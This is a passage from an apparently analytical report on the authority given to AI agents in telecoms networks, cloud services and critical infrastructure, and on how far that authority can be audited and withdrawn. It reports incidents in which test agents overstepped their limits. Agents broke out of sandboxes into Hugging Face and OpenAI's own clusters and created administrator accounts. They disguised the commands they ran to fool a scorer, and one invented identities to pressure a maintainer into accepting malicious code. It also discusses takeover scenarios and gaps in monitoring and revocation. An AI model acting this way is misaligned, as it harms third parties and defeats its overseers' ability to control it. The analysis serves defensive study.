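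These figures are all less certain than they look. The survey had 125 respondents from 80 companies, so a rise of two percentage points amounts to two or three people. The validation counts are hard to compare over time. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) gave a total of 48 certificates in November 2025, eight more than the later figure, perhaps because the earlier total included certificates for Levels 2 and 3.

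The scoring also has problems. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective and high-level, and is working on improvements. Operators use the tool to assess themselves. TM Forum's *DTW Ignite new AN level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4* presents validation as an independent audit of the result, and only evaluators trained on the tool may make a submission. Auditors can catch an operator's wrong answers but can do little about questions that are too vague.

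Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* draws on assessments by 45 telecoms companies between 2024 and 2026. Scores average 3.9 for energy saving, service assurance and network optimisation, 2.7 for fault management, and only 1.9 for network change management, which covers alterations to equipment and configuration, from new services to upgrades. Automation is most advanced where software tunes a network within its existing design and least advanced where it would alter that design. Bain attributes the low score for change management to old support systems, multiple vendors and data scattered across departments. These are practical obstacles, not a decision to keep AI away from configuration, and they would shrink if AI made old systems easier to connect.

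Accenture, a consultancy, found much less confidence about 2030 when it surveyed 250 telecoms executives in January and February 2026. According to Fierce Network's *Accenture*, 22% expected to reach Level 4 by then and another 10% expected to reach Level 5. Since TM Forum's 81% covers "Level 4 or above", the fair comparison is with the sum of Accenture's two figures:

22% + 10% = 32%

The gap is still 49 percentage points, probably in part because some companies aim for Level 4 but don't expect to reach it. The questions may also differ in scope. A company can aim for Level 4 in a few scenarios without expecting its whole network to reach it.

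The surveys also disagree about how autonomous networks are now. Accenture's respondents put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, while TM Forum places most between Levels 2 and 3. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* found an average level of 1.9, with 6% of operators at Level 4, but in an earlier Bain & Company survey 20% of operators claimed Level 4 or 5 in select domains. The answers depend heavily on whether respondents are rating the best part of the network or all of it.

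Accenture's *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026) adds to the confusion by describing Levels 4 and 5 as "conditional to highly autonomous", when "conditional" is TM Forum's name for Level 3. Accenture also thinks the same executives would probably be more optimistic if it asked them again, because AI agents have improved so quickly. Its 32% is therefore better read as what executives expected in early 2026 than as a ceiling. But better agents wouldn't redesign operators' processes for them, and only 17% of operators were doing that in the way Accenture thinks Levels 4 and 5 require.

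Individual companies' plans match the cautious reading. Telefónica began its programme in 2021, had 12 working Level 4 use cases at the end of 2025 and aims for Level 4 by 2030, according to Converge Digest's *Telefónica Targets Level 4 Network Autonomy by 2030*. People still define the intent. Vodafone's notable result in GSMA's *Making autonomous networks real* (2026) is a 3.4 for handling faults across several parts of its network, where it had invested heavily.

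### What operators want before they let go

The clearest statement of the limits that should surround a Level 4 agent comes from *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), by the NGMN Alliance, a mobile operators' group that advises on standards but doesn't set them. NGMN expects operators to hold back from Level 4 until they trust the AI as much as they trust an experienced engineer, and it describes in detail what that would take.

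Each agent would have its own provable identity and a tightly limited role. It would get access just before it needs it, a timer would end that access, and it would keep no permissions after the job finishes. The agent would have to break its goal into specific technical actions and prove it has the right to perform each one. A filter would check that each request was safe and valid before it reached the policy engine. A second filter would check the resulting command before it reached live equipment, because a language model can invent a command that makes no sense. Engineers would also want the agent to try risky changes on a digital twin, a software copy of the network.

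Once the agent acts, other systems would monitor it, contain it if it behaved oddly and reverse its changes. People would have a kill switch, which would also trigger automatically at certain thresholds. NGMN wants the system to shut down in sequence rather than all at once, protecting the live service and saving its logs, because an agent halted halfway through a change could leave the network in a worse state than before. This makes sense for a malfunctioning agent, but the sequence would give a hostile one time to act, and its owner would want to know whether the agent had any control over the sequence.

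Together, these requirements would keep persistence and hold over oversight low, but NGMN Alliance found large gaps in the standards that operators would need in order to meet them. Existing frameworks don't settle how to manage an agent's identity and security across different parts of a network. They don't adequately cover how engineers receive warnings or override decisions while an agent is running. They also lack detailed rules for testing, certifying and supervising agents over their working lives.

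NGMN published this in August 2026, more than halfway through the period in which TM Forum wants operators to concentrate on their first 20 scenarios. Work on how to restrain agents is therefore behind work on what they can do. Each operator could still meet the conditions on its own with proprietary tools, which is easier when the scenarios are narrow. It is harder when agents from several suppliers have to recognise each other's identities and obey the same stop signal.

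Standards would not remove some operators' doubts. In Webb and Bushaus's 2024 survey of 111 people at 82 companies, about a third thought that generative AI either was not mature enough for network operations or should not be used in mission-critical ones. By March 2026, about 32% of operators had introduced it into their operations, according to Fierce Network.

### Cloud providers and corporate IT

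Cloud companies offer customers settings instead of levels, but TM Forum's five functions make it possible to compare them. In Autonomous mode, Microsoft's Azure agent detects a problem, analyses it, decides what to do and acts, which is roughly Level 4 for that task. In Review mode it waits for a person to approve, which is closer to Level 3. AWS's agent is also close to Level 3 when a customer has turned on its directed actions, because a person must request and approve each operation. When directed actions are off, it mostly investigates and recommends.

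An administrator can therefore move the same cloud agent between two levels in seconds by changing a setting. Telecoms companies plan the move from Level 3 to Level 4 for years and announce it with a certificate.

Microsoft sets a firmer limit on depth in Entra, its identity service. A customer can't give the most powerful directory roles, such as Global Administrator, to an account registered as an agent. This rules out the worst version of the identity agent in the invented example, which could grant rights to anyone. But an agent registered as an older kind of software account can still hold these roles, and a separate system controls roles over Azure's servers and storage.

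Forecasts for IT as a whole are much less informative about authority. When the research firm Gartner surveyed more than 700 chief information officers in July 2025, they expected AI alone to do 25% of IT work by 2030 and people using AI to do the other 75%. AI's 25% could consist of answering routine requests through accounts that can barely change anything. An AI system that did only 1% of the work could have far more authority if that work included deciding who is an administrator.

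### Power, water and the law

Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as valves in a waterworks or breakers on a power grid. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators not to let language models make safety decisions, to keep people responsible for safety, and to ensure the plant can keep operating safely when the AI fails. The guidance is not binding, but it recommends giving AI less authority than Level 4, at least for decisions on which safety depends.

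The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the makers and users of high-risk AI, which includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for the job. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

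These duties affect persistence and hold over oversight, but they set no maximum for reach, depth or sector span. A company could lawfully put one system in charge of every substation in a country if people could watch it and stop it. The Act's introductory notes also exclude components that serve only cybersecurity, the job U3 and Agent-4 hold in the scenarios, from the definition of a safety component. An agent that tunes masts to save electricity would probably fall outside the definition as well.

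### The plans on the five dimensions

The table scores the plans the same way as the scenarios. "Not stated" means the plan sets no limit on that dimension, which is different from planning for a high score.

| Plan | Reach | Depth | Persistence | Hold over oversight | Sector span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBN Co's agent | Middle | Middle | Not stated | Not stated | Low |
| TM Forum, Level 4 in one scenario | Middle to high | Middle | Not stated | Not stated | Low |
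| NGMN Alliance, Level 4 with its conditions met | High | Middle | Low | Low | Low |
| Microsoft's Azure agent, Privileged and Autonomous | Middle | Middle, or high if its account can assign rights | Middle | Middle | Low |
| AWS's agent, default settings | Up to high, mostly to read | Low | Middle | Low | Low |
| Level 5 | High | At least middle | Not stated | Not stated | Middle |

Every plan except Level 5 keeps the agent within one organisation's affairs, and no plan sets out to give it access that survives removal. The scenarios end with high scores on both measures, but they start much closer to the plans. If the Azure agent's account can't assign rights, the agent scores the same as Agent-4 does in September 2027 on everything except reach, where it scores one step lower.

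The resemblance is little cause for alarm by itself, because the five dimensions leave out two important facts about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. It is better at hacking than any person, and its work includes designing its successor. An Azure agent that restarts a web service has no comparable opportunity. The match does show that an ordinary commercial grant of authority can look the same on these dimensions as the grant that begins a takeover story.

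### Agents in charge of agents

The NGMN Alliance expects Level 4 networks to have supervisory agents. In its example, a customer reports a fault, and a supervisor that works across the whole network assigns the investigation to an agent for the radio network, which passes part of it to a junior agent. The radio agent finds a possible cause but isn't confident, so the supervisor consults the agent for the core network, the central part that connects calls and data. If the radio and core agents disagree about the cause or propose conflicting repairs, the supervisor decides between them under the operator's policies, and may send out a technician.

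The supervisor might have no permission to touch any equipment. It could still change the radio and core networks by giving instructions to agents that do have permission. If P is what the supervisor may do directly, and R and C are what the radio and core agents will do at its request, its effective authority is

P ∪ R ∪ C

An audit of the supervisor's own account would find only P. NGMN's rule that every agent must prove its right to each action would stop the radio agent from exceeding its role. The rule would not stop a supervisor from combining two permitted actions into a harmful one, such as moving traffic onto part of the core network just as another agent takes that part offline. The operator's policy engine might catch the combination if someone had written a rule for it.

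NGMN holds operators accountable for everything their agents do, but that does not establish who could foresee an agent's mistake. NGMN also notes that there is no standard method for deciding how many agents a network should have, and little guidance on how hierarchies of agents should grow in large networks.

Supervision also affects how agents gain authority. NGMN wants operators to score agents on their accuracy, the success rate of their changes and their false alarms. An agent with a good record could earn more autonomy, and its reputation would directly determine its access. This is a sensible way to detect incompetence but a poor way to detect hidden aims, since Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would score highly. NGMN's other conditions, especially the expiring access, would have to limit such an agent.

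### Level 5

TM Forum's blueprint gives no date for Level 5, and its validation programme covers only Levels 2 to 4. When Thailand's True Corp. scored 4.0 for two of its processes, no operator had scored higher, according to TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation*. Google Fiber, however, was reportedly aiming for Level 5 on its backbone network by the end of 2025, according to Bain & Company. Bain also thinks Level 4 might sometimes bring 90% of the value with less cost and risk, which would give operators a commercial reason to stop there.

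It isn't clear what authority an operator would hand over at Level 5. In TM Forum's table, software takes over the intent function completely. Telecoms Tech News interprets this to mean that the system sets its own goals, which would remove the last decision people make at Level 4. But TM Forum elsewhere calls the function "intent handling", which could mean only that the system translates and manages goals that people still set. The system would then need no instructions on how to meet those goals.

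NGMN Alliance suggests that operators may still need to steer Level 5 systems by declaring what they want, which favours the modest reading. But it also describes systems that would program themselves, handle unforeseen situations and create specialised agents for new kinds of problems. TM Forum adds that Level 5 automation extends across many services and into partners' domains. Because it would cross company boundaries, the table gives Level 5 a middle score on sector span.

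The power to create agents could also raise its depth to high. A new agent needs an account and permissions to act. If a person or a separate system supplies them, the network's authority stays within limits that somebody else sets. If the agent that creates the new one can also give it permissions, its authority resembles that of the identity agent in the invented example. NGMN does not say which arrangement it intends.

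## Do the written limits hold in practice?

The worst case for NBN Co's agent, a broadband outage, depended on its account giving it access only to what its job requires. Operators assume much the same whenever they call an agent's authority bounded. But an audit of an agent's account can badly understate what the agent can do, as it would for NGMN's supervisory agent.

An agent's written authority is what its grant says it may do, and its effective authority is everything it can actually cause once it has that grant. Computer scientists drew this distinction long before companies sold AI agents. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* uses "permission" for what a program may do directly to a file or another program, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. In its example, Alice has permission to read a password file but Bob doesn't. If Alice sends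 Bob copies of the text, he has the authority to read the file even though his permissions haven't changed.

### Where the extra authority comes from

An agent often inherits its authority from the person who starts it, because on most operating systems a program runs with all of that person's rights. Miller and Shapiro point out that a game of Solitaire needs little more than a window to draw in and a file for saved games, yet it could search the player's email and sell what it finds without breaking any of the system's rules. An agent that an engineer starts from their own account likewise gets all of the engineer's rights, and a senior engineer's account may have access to most of the company's systems.

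Sharing credentials has a similar effect. If ten agents use one key, it must grant access to everything any of them needs, so each agent has the combined access of all ten. The server also can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

The largest gains come from being able to change something that has more power. A maintenance script can't do anything on its own, but if a privileged program runs it every night, whoever edits the script decides what that program does. In Clymer's story, U3 captures its company's data centres this way.

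### A small access graph

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its maintenance scripts. The agent's account can only edit files in one script repository. The company's systems form a graph with six nodes: the agent, the repository, a scheduler that runs the scripts, the web servers, the log store and the identity system. An arrow from one node to another means whoever controls the first can make the second do something.

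| From | To | What control of the first node allows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Script repository | Edit any script |
| Script repository | Scheduler | Choose what the scheduler runs tonight |
| Scheduler | Web servers | Run commands as an administrator |
| Scheduler | Log store | Delete logs |
| Identity system | All the others | Grant or remove rights |

To find the agent's effective authority, start with the agent and keep adding every node that an arrow leads to:

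R₀ = {agent}

R₁ = R₀ ∪ {script repository}

R₂ = R₁ ∪ {scheduler}

R₃ = R₂ ∪ {web servers, log store}

R₄ = R₃

The written grant covers one of the other five nodes, while the agent's effective authority covers four. Only the identity system is out of reach, because no arrow leads to it. The grant gives the agent no authority over oversight, but the agent can write a script that makes the scheduler delete the logs, and it needs no new permissions to do so. P*, the earlier count of every permission an agent could obtain, would therefore understate its authority.

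Small changes elsewhere in the graph can greatly change what the agent can reach. If an administrator once signed in to a web server and left behind a working credential for the identity system, the graph gains an arrow from the web servers to the identity system, and the agent can reach everything. If a person must approve each edited script before the scheduler runs it, then without that approval the agent can reach only the repository. Neither change affects the agent's account, so reviewing the account would not reveal either one.

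This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every program along the way will do whatever the agent wants. Miller and Shapiro write that such a bound gives a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The answer for the log store is "maybe", since the scheduler might refuse to run a script that deletes recent logs. For the identity system, the answer is "no", provided the graph includes every arrow and the software works as documented.

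### The confused deputy

Trusting the scheduler may not turn the "maybe" into a "no", even though the scheduler is the company's own software and has no hidden aims. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) explains why with an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Tymshare stored its billing records in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to write debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

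Nothing had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for each file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that identify a file and authorise whoever holds them to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and someone without access to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give.

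AI agents are especially easy to confuse in this way. Many take requests from several people while acting under their own account, and they read text that strangers wrote. The hypothetical patching agent that deleted firewall logs for someone outside the privileged IT group was a confused deputy. AWS's temporary credentials are a partial remedy because they cover only the operation a person approved, but they don't help if that person approves the wrong operation.

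### Can anyone calculate the limit for every system?

An auditor can easily check a graph of six nodes by hand. A large company has thousands of accounts that keep creating files, granting rights and creating more accounts, so the graph changes during the audit. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether any method could determine, for every possible system of this kind, if someone could ever gain a right they lack.

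The model represents a system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file or another subject. The cells list rights, such as "read" or "own". A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the table by entering or deleting a right, or by creating or destroying a subject or an object. A right leaks when a command enters it in a cell that did not contain it. The starting table is unsafe for that right if some sequence of commands could leak it.

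Harrison and colleagues then used permissions to build a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols along an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of tape. A right that the subject holds over itself records the symbol on that square, another right marks the machine's position and state, and ownership links each square to the next. Each move of the machine is a command, which creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape. One particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. A method that could always predict leaks could therefore also predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state. Mathematicians had already proved that no method can do this, so the general question of whether a right can leak is *undecidable*.

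The question becomes decidable if the commands are simple enough. Harrison and colleagues gave a method for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table. They thought such systems were not very realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard this case is to compute, but the general case is still undecidable.

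The question is also decidable if commands can't create anything, because the table then has a fixed size and a computer could in principle check every possible version of it. The number of versions can still be enormous. Take the six nodes above as both rows and columns, and suppose there are four kinds of right. The table then has 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 entries that can each be present or absent, which allows

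2¹⁴⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁴³

different tables. The earlier calculation took only a few steps because it assumed the worst of every program and didn't look for an exact answer.

The 1976 result does not mean that safety is never decidable, though people often read it that way. Harrison and colleagues wrote that it should not discourage anyone from trying to verify operating systems, but that they would have to work on restricted or individual cases. Miller and Shapiro complain about the misreading and count at least three protection systems for which researchers had shown safety to be decidable. According to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on computer security, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system, also in 1976, whose safety a computer can check in time proportional to the system's size.

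This means no auditing tool can settle the question for every possible permission system, but operators can choose rules simple enough to check. A fixed list of accounts that can't grant rights is easy to check. A Level 5 network that creates its own agents and gives them permissions would be harder, because it would use the same operations that make the general case undecidable, but a particular network might still be possible to analyse.

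Even a perfect method would first need a person to judge which subjects are reliable. The owner of a file can always give access away, so a naive test would find nearly every system unsafe. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing "reliable" subjects from the table before testing. Tymshare would surely have considered its compiler reliable. An operator who removes an AI agent from the table on the same grounds is assuming that the agent is reliable, which is what is in doubt in a takeover scenario.

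### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In these models, software enforces the rules as written. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got past limits that software was supposed to enforce. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct access to the internet or to the other agents, but it could install software packages from a server inside OpenAI.

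OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for that server. In May, during earlier training runs, OpenAI found that agents had used it to leave one another notes there, without exploiting any flaw. In July, agents built a new message board on the same server. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the minimal permissions needed to install a package were enough to post a message. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but their written permissions already allowed them to communicate.

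The agents went much further by exploiting flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Each flaw was an arrow missing from the access graph. The agents reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of its production workers, gained full control of at least one production server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that a company manages together.

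On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's own research environment. This gave them tokens for the control-plane services that store OpenAI's secrets and manage identities in its cloud. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data or on its products.

Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. On June 27, responders investigated an alert and found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

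METR, which did not examine the events of July 19, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. The attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. That goal is much less ambitious than U3's, but the five dimensions measure what an AI system can do, regardless of its goal.

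The agents were meant to score low on all five. They scored high on depth and in the middle on sector span, because they had access to the systems of more than one company in the same industry. Their hold over oversight is harder to score. METR found that agents had developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another, and had used it on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both claims could be true if the logs accurately recorded misleading commands.

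### Limits that nobody wrote down

Agents can take unsanctioned actions without escaping their sandbox. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. None of the agents escaped the sandbox or tried to escape it.

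In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concluded that in several cases human vigilance had prevented harm that no technical barrier would have stopped.

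The agents' task concerned a simulated network, but their internet connection let them do almost anything an anonymous person can do online. AISI had not told them to avoid real people, and OpenAI notes that they had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet. OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 2 of the 19 actions. In one of them, it reused a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public, creating a connection between the two agents that nobody had intended.

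In four tests that an outside partner built for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic then had Claude search for similar cases in 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Severe cases therefore seem rare in those transcripts, although Claude was checking the conduct of Claude models.

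| Case | Authority intended | Authority reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | None | Commands on 41 production workers, full control of at least one server, four private code repositories |
| OpenAI's agents inside OpenAI | Their own sandboxes and package installation | Administration of a research cluster, tokens for secrets and identity services |
| AISI's agents | A simulated network, and the internet for downloading tools | Accounts on public websites and messages to real people |
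| Claude in the four incidents | A simulation without internet access | The open internet |

### Did the test settings exaggerate the danger?

All of these agents were taking hacking tests with safeguards switched off, and many faced tasks that may have been impossible. An agent that manages radio masts has a different job and more protection. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used for ChatGPT. A second model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's products would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it checked. OpenAI also believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

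These effects are large enough to make it unreasonable to apply the test rates to ordinary use, but they don't reduce the rates to zero. As a hypothetical example, if a company had 10,000 runs a day and one in ten went out of bounds without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten a day. Ordinary tasks should provoke far fewer attempts than ExploitGym does. Standing instructions also don't reduce what an agent could do if it tried.

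The objection is weakest for AI developers. OpenAI was running its own model on its own machines, and U3 and Agent-4 also start inside the companies that built them. When a developer tests its strongest model with the safeguards off, the safeguards on its commercial products don't provide protection during the test.

Defenders of narrow grants can also point out that most runs stayed within their limits, including 112 of AISI's 122. The grant probably deserves less credit for this than it seems to, because AISI intentionally gave agents access to the internet. The difference between models was much larger. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounts for the other nine runs:

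Mythos 5: 9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 ÷ 35 ≈ 3%

Other five models: 0 ÷ 44 = 0%

The 21% is an unreliable estimate of how Mythos 5 behaves in general, because most of the actions came from one long line of activity. Later agents in it took over accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some prompts also contained mistakes that made the task seem impossible without exceeding the limits. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents believed they were acting in the real world.

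The task affected how agents behaved at OpenAI too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could finish their work legitimately had less reason to test what else they could reach. Operators might therefore see an agent behave well for months and learn little about its effective authority until they give it a job it can't do.

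The Hugging Face break-in provides better evidence that narrow grants hold, because limits there stopped agents that were actively trying to gain more authority. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials belonging to a single production machine. The credentials let it read information about that machine, but the system denied its requests for the cluster's wider listings and stored secrets. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, but did not get into Modal's underlying platform.

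### How much authority organisations already grant

Few organisations seem to put that kind of limit first. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change live production systems with nobody checking its work. While 84% claimed to see how AI systems access their data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

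If the two questions went to the same people, at least

70% + 51% − 100% = 19% + 2% = 21%

of the organisations have removed a human approval and can't fully audit the agents that act instead. The true overlap is probably larger, since 21% is the lowest figure that the answers allow.

The survey relies on managers' accounts of their own organisations, and a decision that no longer needs approval could be as minor as closing a support ticket. Some of the interpretation also comes from Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, which has a commercial interest in the results because it sells software for containing intruders. The reported problems are at least consistent with the incidents at the AI companies. Three in four organisations reported an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter reported that an AI system had connected to another system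 without security approval.

Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top. Nandakumara's explanation is that companies don't want to disrupt an agent that has become useful, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

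## Can the authority be withdrawn once it is in use?

Companies that plan to restrict a useful agent later assume they can take back its authority. When they call that authority revocable, they usually mean that an administrator can disable the agent's account. The agent may not stop when its account is disabled, and the company may not be able to operate without it.

### Six steps

Suppose a maintenance agent starts misconfiguring its company's servers. To withdraw its authority completely, the company has to get through six steps.

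| Step | What the company has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Realise that the agent is causing harm | The logs look normal, or nobody reads them |
| Decide | Choose to stop it | The evidence is unclear, or stopping looks too expensive |
| Cancel credentials | Disable the account and its keys | Some servers go on accepting them, or the agent has others |
| End running work | Stop open sessions, queued jobs and sub-agents | Another service has already accepted the job |
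| Undo changes | Restore settings and data | No clean copy exists, or the data has left the company |
| Run the service without the agent | Give the work to people or another system | Too few people still know how to do it |

The first two steps can take far longer than the technical ones. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), one of the incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems went undetected for months. OpenAI's staff noticed agents misusing the package server in June but let the run continue. Delay also makes the damage harder to undo. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer whom TechTarget interviewed, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then base further actions on it.

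### How long cancelled credentials keep working

When a program signs in, an identity service typically gives it an access token, which it shows to every other service it uses. Those services can check the token's signature and expiry time themselves, without asking whether anyone has cancelled it. Microsoft's tokens last an hour by default. An agent that takes two actions a second with a new one-hour token can therefore take

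2 × 60 × 60 = 7,200 actions

before it expires, even if an administrator disables the account immediately. If the administrator acts at a random point in the hour, the average is half that, or 3,600.

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026), of the security company Aikido, measured how long keys with no expiry time keep working after their owner deletes them. In ten trials, Leon created and deleted keys, then sent three to five requests a second until the keys stopped working. They lasted between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16, although Google told users on the deletion screen that deleted keys could no longer be used. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Two other types of Google credential stopped working much sooner, so the long delay isn't an unavoidable result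 of running a huge network.

| Credential | Time it may keep working | Actions at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | 10 |
| Newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | 120 |
| Microsoft token, with faster revocation | Up to 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| Google API key, median trial | About 16 minutes | 1,920 |
| Google API key, longest trial | About 23 minutes | 2,760 |
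| Microsoft token, default | Up to 1 hour | 7,200 |

The figures for Google API keys are upper limits, because some servers reject a deleted key sooner than others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

The kind of action an agent takes can matter more than the number. Leon cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS keys still worked for four seconds and could create new credentials in that time. An agent taking two actions a second could try this eight times, and only one attempt would have to succeed. The restart agent in the invented example could do nothing comparable in its last hour, because it can't issue credentials.

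Microsoft's faster method is continuous access evaluation. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the identity service and the services that accept its tokens exchange notices of security events as they happen, so a service can refuse a token that hasn't expired. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives a target of near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. With this protection, tokens can last up to 28 hours, because the signal is supposed to end access before they expire. This is safer than a one-hour token as long as the signal arrives. If it doesn't, access could continue for many more hours.

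The protection also covers less for software than for people. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says that the protection applies only to requests to one service, Microsoft Graph, and doesn't support managed identities, which the Azure SRE Agent uses to sign in. Operators could instead remove the agent's roles, but Sumarigo-MSFT (2024), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, wrote that this could take up to 10 minutes. If the managed identity had its role through a group, the change could take several hours.

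Even software that should qualify for fast revocation hasn't always received it. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a test in which a deleted software identity's token kept working for up to 24 hours after issue, contrary to the documentation. At two actions a second, software could take as many as 172,800 actions in that time. This was one person's test, and Microsoft may have fixed the fault since. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses a Microsoft community post from August that promises instant revocation for such tokens.

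Standards could extend fast revocation beyond one company's products. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final specifications for sharing security events between identity systems in real time. Its *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets the minimum features products need to exchange signals such as "session revoked". IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from July, describes how AI agents should use these and other existing standards. All of this makes it faster to cancel credentials, provided the service receiving the signal acts on it.

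### Work that outlives the account

Cancelling credentials doesn't necessarily stop work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a remote worker, a program that does jobs for two authorities, A and B. A task under A's authority puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. A's controller then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the local process exit. All three steps appear to have worked, but the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still act on the reservation. Shutting down the worker would prevent this but would also stop B's legitimate work.

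The proposed solution is to record which authority each job depends on. To withdraw A's authority, the system stops issuing anything new under it. Every service that could carry out a job then sets up a *fence*, a check that rejects work depending on A. Finally, the system accounts for every message that was in transit between services. It reports that the authority has ended, that it is still in effect, or that its status can't be determined, and it never treats a timeout as success.

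Zhu and Wang tested this on a small simulated system with no real cloud providers. A scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that also retired the authority but had no fence. Four runs with fences rejected it, including one after a restart. The tests show how the method works, but not how often real services would support it. If a provider offers no way to inspect or block its pending work, the method can't certify that the work has stopped.

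Authority is harder to withdraw from an agent that has started other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" under which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. A copy of the agent made outside the scheme would have no derived credential to revoke. Businesses in the scheme would refuse to deal with the copy, but it could still deal with everyone else. The scheme also wouldn't bind the governments that host Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project scenario.

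Some changes can't be undone even after all the work has stopped. NBN Co's system can reverse a change that doesn't improve customers' connections, but a company can't take back an email that an outsider has read. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a result an agent has stored inside the company can remain after access to its source is lost, and that retrying an operation can repeat it when nobody knows whether the first attempt succeeded.

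### Formal and real authority

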